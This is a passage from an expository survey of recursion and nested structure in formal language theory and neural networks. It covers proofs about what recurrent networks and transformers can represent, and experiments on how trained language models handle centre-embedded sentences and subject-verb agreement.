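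A simplicity prior can also favour an infinite language when the true one is finite. Yang gave the 2017 learner strings from a language containing only a, aa and aaa. A program that can keep adding a's indefinitely is shorter than one that stops at three, so the learner needed extra data to rule out longer strings. If the recursive grammar scores better on a small corpus of Pirahã, the result might therefore reflect the grammar's shorter rules more than how the speakers talk.

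Some linguists would reject the test whatever its outcome. *On recursion* (2014) argues that recursion is a property of the procedure that builds sentences, and that equating it with embedded phrases in the sentences is a mathematical error. On this definition, Pirahã speakers could have a recursive procedure without ever embedding one clause in another. But the loop that generates "the old old man comes" also applies to its own output, so recursion in this sense is compatible with a Markov model. Chomsky's proof needs unlimited centre-embedding. If Pirahã lacks it, a finite-state grammar may be enough for Pirahã, though none is enough for English.

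## How much nesting neural networks can represent

Chomsky proved that no finite-state machine can generate exactly the strings of aⁿbⁿ. There is no equally general proof about neural networks, because what they can represent depends on how precisely they store numbers and how many sequential steps they can take. Any real network with a fixed context window is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. Researchers therefore prove theorems about idealised networks that accept text of any length, just as Chomsky ignored the limits of a speaker's memory in his proof.

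### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers called hidden units, after each one. If these numbers can have unlimited precision, a single one can store every bracket that is still open. Suppose the digit 1 stands for an open round bracket and 2 for an open square one. To store a new bracket, the network adds its digit to the number and divides by ten. Starting from zero, the string ([( produces 0.1, then 0.21, then 0.121. The first decimal digit is always the most recent open bracket, so the network can check whether the next closing bracket matches it. To remove the matched bracket, the network multiplies the number by ten and subtracts the digit, which turns 0.121 back into 0.21.

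According to *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Korsky and Berwick used a binary version of this method in 2019 to prove that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can recognise context-free languages. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved in 1992 that such networks can carry out any computation if they also have unlimited time.

Real networks store each number with fixed precision. If each open bracket takes one decimal digit and the network keeps seven digits, an eighth open bracket would erase the first. More generally, a network with d units of p bits each has at most 2ᵖᵈ states, so Chomsky's theorem applies to it and it can't handle nesting of unlimited depth.

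But the limit on nesting depth can be high. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* gives an explicit design for an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. For 100,000 kinds of bracket nested up to three deep, the LSTM needs 150 units, 50 for each level. A network with one unit for each state of the equivalent finite-state machine would need about 10¹⁵ units. No design could reduce the LSTM's memory by more than a constant factor, because any device must distinguish all the possible lists of open brackets.

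### Hard attention and soft attention

A transformer has no running memory of this kind and uses attention to bring in information from other positions. Some early theory assumed hard attention, in which a position gives all its weight to a single other position. Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that no transformer with hard attention can recognise the strings with an even number of b's, or the correctly nested strings with two kinds of bracket.

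Hahn takes any transformer proposed for deciding whether a string has an even number of b's, and fixes some of the symbols in a long string so that they attract the network's attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. But changing any single a to b changes whether the number of b's is even, so the transformer must get some strings wrong.

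A two-state machine recognises that language, so Hahn's result looks even worse for transformers than Chomsky's proof was for Markov models. But real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over many positions, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) explains that Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. Under certain smoothness conditions, changing one symbol in a string of length N changes the network's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The difference doesn't disappear, so a network that can amplify small differences may still recover it. Some versions of layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position, can provide this amplification.

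### Counting one kind of bracket

Soft attention can count, which is enough to check strings with one kind of bracket. Yang and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that does this, based on work by Bhattamishra and colleagues. It represents each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. In the first layer, each position gives equal weight to itself and everything before it, so attention computes the average of the values up to that point. A negative average means that more brackets have closed than opened, and the network records the size of that negative average as an error. The second layer averages the errors. The table works through the string `)(()`.

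| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average so far | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the last position the average is zero, so the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. But the errors average 1/18 instead of zero, so the string is not correctly nested.

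This two-layer transformer can handle nesting of any depth, which no finite-state machine can do, but it needs more numerical precision for longer strings. In a string of length N, the smallest error that the network may have to detect is about 1/N², so each doubling of the length requires about two more bits. Theorists therefore often assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the length. A single-layer transformer can recognise these strings only if the size of the network grows with the length of the string.

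### Matching several kinds of bracket

Counting each kind of bracket separately fails on the string ([)], because the round and square brackets each balance even though they are wrongly nested. A transformer can instead remove matching pairs from the inside out. In ([()])[], it first removes the innermost round brackets and the last two square brackets, since each pair is adjacent. This leaves ([]), whose square brackets are now adjacent. Removing them leaves (), which also matches. In ([)], no adjacent brackets match, so the transformer removes nothing and rejects the string.

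In Yang and colleagues' version, each position has a marker showing whether its bracket still needs a partner. Attention finds the nearest unmatched bracket on each side, and the rest of the layer compares the brackets and updates the marker. Each round handles one level of nesting. Yao and colleagues proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) that D + 1 layers of hard attention are enough for any number of bracket kinds nested up to D levels deep. For two kinds and twenty levels, that means 21 layers, while the finite-state machine needs 2,097,151 states. But the layers are separate copies of one procedure, much as the machine has separate copies of its rules, so a twenty-first level requires another layer.

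Combining the two methods removes this limit. Counting gives the depth of every bracket, and a closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. Attention can look that bracket up without working through the levels in between. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* also proves that two layers of soft attention can generate the bounded languages, whatever the maximum depth. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, credit Hayakawa and Sato with a 2024 proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise strings with several kinds of bracket and no limit on depth, if its precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Nesting itself is therefore not a Chomsky-style barrier for transformers of this kind.

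The assumption about precision is essential. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) studies transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings, the numbers that normally mark where each symbol is. These networks can't recognise strings of even one kind of bracket nested up to two levels deep, although a three-state machine can. With ordinary attention, they can determine whether something occurred earlier in the string but can't single out the symbol just before the current one. Adding attention that covers only the previous position lets them recognise one-level strings like ()(), but still not all strings with two levels.

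### Steps that cannot run in parallel

A twelve-layer transformer performs twelve rounds of computation whether its input has ten words or a thousand. Each round updates every position at once. A finite-state machine takes one step per word, so a thousand words take a thousand steps in sequence.

To describe what a fixed number of rounds can achieve, theorists compare transformers to circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and their number may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines why transformers with logarithmic precision are in this class. The hardest part of a layer is attention,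 which has to average N numbers, and majority gates can do this in a fixed number of steps. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore replace each layer, and stacking these circuits keeps the total depth fixed because the number of layers doesn't change with the input.

Some finite-state languages probably fall outside TC⁰. One example uses strings of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, such as "swap the first two cups" and "move the last cup to the front". The language consists of the strings that return all the cups to their original places. A machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can recognise it. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, cite the mathematical version of this language as one that no fixed-depth transformer can recognise if TC⁰ differs from NC¹. NC¹ is a class of problems for circuits whose depth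 grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

A TC⁰ circuit can recognize the even-number language without taking a step for each symbol, by counting all the b's at once and checking whether the total is even. For the cups, the order of the instructions matters, and there is no comparable shortcut if the conjecture is true.

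Chomsky's hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of grammar they need, with finite-state languages at the bottom and context-free languages above them. Fixed-depth transformers don't fit at any level. They can recognise unlimited nesting of brackets, which no finite-state machine can do. But if the standard conjecture holds, they can't recognise the cup language, and they also can't recognise some context-free languages, including the language of true logical formulas such as "(true or false) and true". Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that the hierarchy suits devices that process a string step by step, while transformers do a fixed number of parallel steps.

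### Repeating layers and adding blank space

If a fixed number of layers is the obstacle, a network can reuse its layers. Jerad and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it repeats a block of layers a number of times proportional to log N, where N is the input's length, and has about N⁶ blank symbols added to the end of the input. These symbols, called padding, carry no information at first but give the network space to store intermediate results.

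To decide whether a string is grammatical, the network has to identify which stretches form which kinds of phrase. Starting with the innermost phrase and working outward would take a round for every level of nesting, and a long string can have hundreds of levels. The method avoids this by also considering phrases with a gap. In "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit", one part of the network can check that "the cat that the dog chased" is a noun phrase while another checks that "the rat that … bit" would be a noun phrase if the gap contained one.

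Camille Jordan proved in 1869 that any tree can be cut at a point that leaves no piece with more than half of the original (rounded up). Repeating such cuts reduces a thousand-word string to single words in roughly ten rounds, up to a constant factor. The large amount of padding is due to phrases with gaps. Each such phrase has four boundaries, so there are about N⁴ of them, each with about N² possible places for the next cut.

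The network needs less padding if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that no string has more than one derivation. It needs even less if each rule also has at most one category on its right-hand side, as in the grammars for aⁿbⁿ and the mirror-image language. The last two columns of the table ignore constant factors.

| Grammar | Padding | Repetitions | Padding for 1,000 symbols | Repetitions for 1,000 symbols |
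|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | N⁶ | log N | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| Unambiguous | N³ | log² N | 10⁹ | 100 |
| Unambiguous, at most one category per right-hand side | N² | log N | 10⁶ | 10 |

These figures apply when some of the attention can look ahead. If every position can look only backwards, as in most language models, each exponent of N in the padding column rises by one. English is ambiguous, as "They are flying planes" shows, so the results that need less padding don't cover it directly. But the theorem shows only that N⁶ padding symbols are enough. Particular languages can need far fewer, and strings of brackets need neither padding nor repeated layers.

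Repeating a block also brings a transformer closer to having a recursive rule. The block takes its own output as input, so the same parameters can handle a clause and a clause inside it, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own parameters.

### What reasoning text adds

Most current language models can also gain extra steps by writing intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model adds each new token to its input and runs all its layers again. For the cups, a transformer could write down their order after every instruction, which would take about a thousand short notes for a thousand instructions. At each step, it would need only the latest order and the next instruction to continue.

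How much this helps depends on the length of the notes. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to log N, with logarithmic precision, still recognises only languages in TC⁰. If it writes a number of tokens proportional to N, it can compute anything that takes linear time. If the number of tokens can be any polynomial in N, transformers can recognise exactly the languages that an ordinary computer can recognise in polynomial time. These include every context-free language, since standard parsing algorithms take time proportional to N³. With no limit on the notes, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

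The notes help a model the way a pencil helps a reader pair up the nouns and verbs of a deeply nested sentence, but they must fit in the context window. Unless the model has worked out a nested sentence before writing it, it must choose each verb without stopping to make notes.

### Recognising a string and predicting the next word

Most of these theorems are about recognition, where a network decides whether a complete string belongs to a language. A language model has to predict what can come next at every point in a string. After `([`, for example, it should allow another opening bracket or `]`, but not `)`. A good enough predictor can be used as a recogniser by checking that it allowed each symbol in a string at the point where it occurred.

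Good average predictions are much weaker evidence. In the even-number language, both a and b can follow any beginning, and the number of b's so far affects only whether the string can end. If strings average about a hundred symbols, a model that ignores the count mispredicts only where they end, and it may still score well overall.

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers for grammars that have no recursion and whose derivations all have the same number of levels, d. They prove that, after every possible beginning of a sentence, the transformer gives the words that can't come next a total probability below some small limit. It has d blocks of attention followed by 5d + 7 simpler layers, and each block combines the phrases at one level into the phrases at the next. A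 grammar with six levels therefore takes six blocks and 37 further layers. A finite-state machine for the same grammar must track combinations of unfinished categories, and with ten categories there could be as many as 10⁶ combinations.

The theorem fits the common idea that deeper layers represent larger phrases, but it doesn't show that deeper nesting requires a deeper network. Brackets are a counterexample, because a fixed number of layers can handle them at any depth. The construction also needs separate attention for every tree shape, and Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound loose for real English text. The grammars are not recursive, so each one generates only finitely many sentences, and the theorem's contribution is a compact way to represent them.

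### What training finds

All the transformers in these proofs have parameters that a mathematician chose, and training may not find them.

Transformers can sometimes learn nested grammars through training. In an experiment that Nandakumar and colleagues describe, Allen-Zhu and Li trained twelve-layer transformers on artificial context-free grammars with strings of up to 729 tokens. The languages have more than 10⁸⁰ strings, too many to memorise, but the transformers generated correct strings almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li could also recover the grammar's categories from the networks' internal numbers with a linear formula. These grammars have a fixed number of levels, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether the networks could handle deeper nesting.

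Jerad and colleagues trained ordinary, looped and padded transformers to recognise several context-free languages. Each figure in the table is the percentage of strings that the best of five runs classified correctly. The padding was proportional to N, far less than the general theorem uses.

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| One kind of bracket | 85 | 86 | 86 |
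| Two kinds of bracket | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Mirror-image strings | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas ("true or false") | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas ("true false or") | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain from looping was eight points, on formulas that put each operator after its inputs. This agrees with Jerad and colleagues' earlier proof that looping without padding is enough for that notation. Most of the other gains were small. The trained fixed-depth transformer misclassified a tenth of the strings when tested on aⁿbⁿ. Its architecture can represent that language exactly, so the errors must come from training.

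Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained transformers. Their main experiment used four-layer transformers, up to 65,536 training examples and inputs of up to 256 symbols. The networks learned to predict brackets nested up to four deep at every length, whether there were one or two kinds of bracket. When nesting depth was unlimited, they succeeded only on inputs of up to 64 symbols. Under the theory based on TC⁰, 17 of the 19 tasks should be easy, but the networks solved only eight of those 17 at the full length. Across the seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were generally more reliable than predictions that it would be easy.

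Deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s is a clear case of a task that a transformer can represent but doesn't learn. There are only 256 strings of eight binary digits, but after training on 65,536 examples of that length, the networks classified just 49.7 to 59.1 per cent of the training examples correctly, when guessing would give about 50. Altabaa and colleagues favour Hahn and Rofin's (2024) explanation that the parameter settings that work are isolated because changing any digit changes the answer. A slight change to those settings ruins the result, so gradual adjustment is unlikely to reach them.

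A harder test of nesting is to train on short strings and test on longer ones. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. As their theory predicted, none of the networks without position encodings generalised perfectly on one kind of bracket nested up to two levels deep. Altabaa and colleagues trained on up to 32 symbols and tested on up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and position encoding with five runs each. The counting method gives a general two-layer solution for one kind of bracket with unlimited depth, but only one of the 135 runs reached the required accuracy at every length, and it used no position encodings. No run did so for two kinds of bracket, even with a limit on depth.

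Large pretrained models did no better on this test. Altabaa and colleagues gave five of them instructions and three solved examples but didn't let them write out any reasoning. None solved the bracket tasks at 128 symbols. With reasoning, GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, solved most of the other tasks at that length but still failed on brackets. Altabaa and colleagues think the format probably caused this failure, because the model had to list every bracket that could come next at every position.

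## How trained language models handle nested sentences

GPT-5's trouble with listing brackets is weak evidence about its English. To test a model's English, researchers write a sentence with one clause inside another and check whether the model gives a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with its subject than to the one that doesn't.

### Holds or hold

Suppose a model gets the beginning "The keys that the man near the cabinet". The next verb's subject is "man", so "holds" should be more probable than "hold". After "holds", "are" should be more probable than "is" because its subject is "keys". If half the test sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, a model that ignores the nouns will be right about half the time. The test doesn't let the model finish the sentence freely because, as Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*,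 many different verbs could grammatically complete it.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement in LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. An LSTM trained specifically to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural made errors on 0.83 per cent of sentences. One trained only to predict the next word made errors on 6.78 per cent, and did worse than simple systems that used only the nouns. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

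The 2020 review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* describes 2018 experiments in which Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word. The networks got number agreement right in a high proportion of Wikipedia sentences in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. That same year, however, Marvin and Linzen wrote their own test sentences and found that LSTMs did poorly on ones like "The farmer that the parents love swims". Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so a network can fail on them and still have excellent average accuracy.

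### Three extra words

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) asked whether transformers do better. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM on sentences with one subject-verb pair nested inside another. In the short version, "The keys that the man holds are", the inner noun and verb are next to each other. The long version puts "near the cabinet" between them. Each noun could be singular or plural.

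On the short sentences, all four GPT-2 models were nearly perfect on the inner verb, and the largest was nearly perfect on both verbs. The three extra words made every model worse. For one combination, a singular noun between two plural ones, accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", GPT-2 usually gave "hold" a higher probability than the correct "holds". According to Lappin, the version published in 2022 reports the same failure in five variants of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, another kind of transformer.

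A score below chance is more informative than a score of 50 per cent. If GPT-2 had simply lost the information that "man" is singular, it would have been right about half the time. It was wrong more often than that, so something must favour the plural, and the sentence has two plural nouns. The model may follow the majority, but then it should also fail on "The key that the men near the cabinet", where most of the nouns are singular. The LSTM fell below chance on both combinations, and the transformers only on the first. All the models had more trouble with singular subjects than with plural ones, a bias that psychologists have also found in English speakers.

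Distance can't explain the failure, because the outer verb is even further from its subject and every model was above chance on that verb. Chomsky's theorem doesn't explain it either. Two nouns that can each be singular or plural give only four combinations, so a tiny finite-state machine could keep track of them and pass this test.

People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance in an earlier experiment with Italian sentences. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers, like LSTMs, fall short in recursive processing.

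Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unequal because people in these experiments get instructions, whereas the models got only the beginning of a sentence. He tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin reports that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better in the more complex cases, while the larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey by Raphaël Millière, adds that people may also need some practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

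A network can't learn English agreement from two sentences, so the examples must mainly have helped Chinchilla use something it had already learned. It could also have learned a shortcut from them. In the long sentences that Lakretz and colleagues used, the first verb always agrees with the second noun, and a model might learn that pattern without analysing any clauses. Testing on sentences nested more deeply than any of the examples would rule this out.

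The two studies also differ in the size of their models. Even the smaller Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so size may explain some of the improvement over GPT-2. Size can't explain the improvement from two examples to eight, which occurred within the same model. Given Lampinen's result, the GPT-2 result shows only what one family of models predicts without a prompt and is not evidence of a limit on transformers.

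### Who chased whom

Verb agreement is a coarse test because it has only two possible answers, singular or plural. Questions about meaning can require a model to pick the right noun from several.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models and a large group of English speakers on sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat," followed by a question such as "Who did the student like?" The models' prompts contained solved examples, but none with this structure. GPT-5 and o3 answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly, and people answered 32.3 per cent correctly. Small open models varied widely, and one scored 20 per cent.

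The human score is low partly because of the procedure. Participants saw the words one at a time, two per second, and could not look back. An answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. A transformer can draw on every word of the sentence while it answers.

Another problem is that the question was always about the innermost clause. The words "the teacher that the student liked" occur together in the sentence and contain the answer, so a model could ignore the rest. GPT-5's score of 98 per cent on this question therefore doesn't show that it can match all three nouns with their verbs.

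In a 2025 paper, *Sparks of pure competence in LLMs*, Daniel Hardt asked language models about nouns and their actions in sentences with one to four levels of embedding. The title recalls Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A model with more working memory than a person might reveal what the grammar allows, without the errors people make. GPT-4 stayed accurate up to three or four levels. Amouyal and colleagues report that models did almost perfectly on Hardt's sentences when given examples.

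Hardt's test does not rule out guessing from meaning, though. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", anyone who knows about cats and dogs can guess which animal meowed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a set of 360 sentences designed to measure how much such guessing contributes. Half the sentences describe familiar events. In the other half, each noun has verbs that suit a different noun, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Both halves have the same clause structure, so a model that relied only on structure should do equally well on both. The sentences have one to six levels of embedding, and 9,720 questions cover every noun in every sentence.

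The table gives the percentage of correct answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on the simplest questions, such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?"

| Levels | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
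| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

When Claude answered directly, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from about 4 points at one level of nesting to 38 at six. A sentence with six levels has seven nouns, so random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Claude did much better than that even on the implausible sentences, so it was using some of the structure. But a large part of its success on the plausible ones must have come from knowing which verbs suit which nouns, and a rule of grammar doesn't depend on that.

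Letting the same model reason by writing out intermediate steps removes most of the problem. It then answered 91.9 per cent of these questions correctly at six levels, even when the sentences were implausible. This is much like Miller and Chomsky's speaker, who has the rules but needs a pencil to apply them. Reasoning also improved the results of DeepSeek's and Google's models, but generally more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so it did not narrow the gap for every model.

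In one reasoning trace, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to match "bicycle" to its verb in a sentence containing "orbited cycled around". It picked "cycled around" because bicycles cycle, although the structure required "orbited". In another trace, it worked through the clauses and then rejected the answer they led to because the event was so unlikely.

The implausible sentences are harder to read for reasons besides their meaning, which could explain some of the gap. One ends "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", where it is hard to tell where one verb stops and the next begins. On the benchmark's questions about causes and consequences, Claude without reasoning got only about half right even at one level of nesting, so low scores on them at six levels can't all be due to nesting.

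Madhusudan and colleagues compared the models with people, but the human study was a pilot with 24 participants, three for each of eight sentences. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83 per cent at one level of nesting, 67 at two, 39 at three and 72 at four. There was only one plausible sentence at each level, so the rise at four probably reflects that particular sentence and isn't evidence that people find four levels easier than three. The pilot can't support the claim that people use plausibility differently from models.

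A model can also analyse a sentence explicitly. The linguist Gašper Beguš tested models on 30 newly written sentences, including "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology" (Quanta Magazine, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o1 analysed that sentence with a syntactic tree.

However, the analysis a model writes may not determine its answer. To test this, Boman proposes inserting a correct analysis into the text before the model answers, then changing one noun–verb pairing in it. If the model's choice of verb changes only at that pairing, the written analysis helps determine the answer. These experiments are still under way.

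### Seven, ten and twenty-four levels

Most tests of deeper nesting in 2026 have used artificial tasks instead of English. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested eleven open-weight models by giving them a list of short functions and asking for the result of a chain of them, each applied to the output of the one before. Accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent for a single function. The best model scored 52 per cent on a chain of four and 15 per cent on a chain of eight.

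The experimenters then gave each model one function at a time and passed its answer to the next call. Eight models now solved between 43 and 99 per cent of the chains of eight functions. One of them, Mistral-Small-24B, solved 70 per cent of the chains of twenty-four, which requires about 98.5 per cent accuracy at each step. The other three models, all from the OLMo-2 family, hardly improved.

This result is useful to software developers, but the recursion isn't all in the model. An outside program keeps track of the chain and determines the next question, while the model handles only one level at a time. The model and the program together behave like a recursive rule.

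Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, tested GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. It solved all five long chains of arithmetic with little nesting, but only two of five expressions nested seven deep, although the chains had more terms. Ten expressions aren't much evidence. If nesting made no difference, a model that got seven of the ten right would still solve all five chains about one time in twelve. The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, solved them all, though it may have used a calculator or a program.

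Language models also rely on the meanings of words in artificial languages. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) gave models the grammar of an invented command language for robots, with commands nested ten levels deep, and asked them to reason before answering. The models became much worse at producing commands with the right meaning when meaningless tokens replaced the language's keywords. Renaming a context-free grammar's symbols doesn't change how it works, so this is the same weakness that models showed on CenterBench with implausible sentences, such as those about horses that trumpet.

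English sentences from one informal benchmark appear to have much deeper nesting, but the depth count doesn't separate centre-embedding from right-branching. *HypotaxBench* (2026) asked 27 models to write the most deeply nested sentence they could, and an automatic parser counted clauses nested 24 deep in one by Qwen 3.5-122B. Most of the models reached their depth with relative clauses, which can be chained, as in "the cat that bit the rat that ate the cheese". A finite-state grammar can produce such chains without limit.

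None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026 on deeply centre-embedded English. The models in CenterBench are well over a year old, and their successors may well do better. On the evidence so far, good models match nouns with verbs reliably at one or two levels of embedding, get worse with depth when they answer directly, and regain most of the lost accuracy when they can write out the steps.

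### Training on a grammar with a known depth

Even a perfect score on sentences nested six levels deep wouldn't show that a commercial model had generalized beyond its training text. Nobody outside the company knows what that text contained, and the internet is full of linguists' nested sentences about rats, cats and dogs. To test a network on a depth of nesting that was absent from its training text, researchers have to train one themselves.

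*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reports that transformers learned artificial grammars almost perfectly. These grammars are difficult to parse because a short stretch of a string often fits several categories, and only the surrounding symbols determine which one is right. The standard method is dynamic programming, which records every category each short stretch could belong to, then combines these records to find the possible categories of longer stretches.

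BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in missing words, did worse on very deep nesting. This may be because the words on either side of a gap are often enough to identify the missing word, so working out the larger phrases does little to improve the model's predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models trained only on error-free strings were worse at continuing text that contained mistakes than models whose training data included some mistakes.

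Schulz and colleagues found that as small transformers learn a grammar, their error on all its parts falls at the same time. Children, by contrast, master simple phrases first and then combine them. Training on one part alone before moving to the whole grammar lowered the final error only in the smallest networks. It also made the attention layers of networks with different random starting points represent the strings more similarly, including in larger networks.

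Their mathematics connects a model's error directly to recursion. Take the grammar S → x, with probability p, and S → (S and S), with probability 1 − p. An S contains on average 2(1 − p) smaller S's. If a model makes an average error of C at each use of the rules, and handles an inner S exactly as well as an outer one, then its total error D on a whole string satisfies

D = C + 2(1 − p)D, so D = C / (2p − 1).

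The total is 1.25 times C when p = 0.9, five times C when p = 0.6, and fifty times C when p = 0.51. At p = 0.5 or below, the average string is infinitely long. When Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on this grammar with different values of p, its error grew roughly as the formula predicts.

The formula depends on the model treating an inner phrase like an outer one, which a recursive rule guarantees. Schulz and colleagues tested this assumption on a transformer that had learned a simple language of nested brackets with a very low average error. They gave it longer and longer beginnings. The error stayed low when they added bracket pairs side by side, but kept growing when they added open brackets, one inside the next.

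This failure is surprising because the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same after every one of these beginnings. The network could have got them right by ignoring the open brackets, as a context-free rule does, instead of counting them. Training did little to correct the failure because deeply nested strings are rare. In a language where each further level is half as likely as the last, only about one string in a million has more than twenty levels, so even a large error on those strings barely changes the average loss that training minimises.

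Schulz and colleagues conjecture that some setting of the same small network's parameters would model the brackets correctly to a great depth, but that training doesn't find it. That would fit the proofs about what transformers can represent. In an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, recurrent networks trained on an artificial language also failed on nesting deeper than their training data contained, even when that data included nesting five levels deep. So the shallow nesting of ordinary text can't be the only reason networks fail to extend a pattern to greater depths.

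Training on sentences can lead a network to learn a rule based on sentence structure, even when the data also fit a simpler rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald describe two experiments in which networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "Eagles that are alive can fly" into "Can eagles that are alive fly?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned the word-order rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. This is encouraging for statistical learners, but it doesn't show how many levels of nesting a network can apply the rule to.

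The equivalent experiment on depth would train models on English text with the deeply nested sentences removed. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses this method to study what evidence a model needs to learn structural agreement. It deletes training sentences whose embedding depth exceeds a chosen limit. It also deletes sentences in which a noun of the wrong number comes between a subject and its verb, since these are direct evidence that the nearest noun doesn't control agreement. If a model trained without such sentences still got the agreement right in them, it would have to be generalising from simpler sentences.

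### Looking inside the networks

A network can pass any of these tests with a shortcut that nobody thought of, so researchers also examine the lists of numbers it computes for each word. They may train a probe, a simple formula that uses those numbers to predict a property of the sentence, such as how many links separate two words in the sentence's tree. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "keys" and "are" are eight words apart, but a tree can link them directly as subject and verb, while the neighboring words "cabinet" and "holds" have no direct link. If the probe can recover such distances in new sentences, the numbers must contain more than word order.

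Futrell and Mahowald cite probes and interventions as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, in forms abstract enough to transfer between languages. They accept that the trees a model represents can be wrong and that its representations don't always generalise as people's do.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Interventions provide stronger evidence because researchers change the network's internal values and observe the effect on the output. For example, a model might process two sentences that are identical except that one begins with "The key" and the other with "The keys". Researchers then copy some of the internal values from the "keys" run into the "key" run. If this makes "are" more probable than "is", the copied values carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

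A mechanism found in this way might work only for the words used to find it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, therefore repeats its tests with 13 new subject nouns, such as "lawyer" and "nurse", and with 36 pairs of verb forms. Its sentences have a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, so these checks test whether the mechanism works for new words but not whether it works for deeper nesting.

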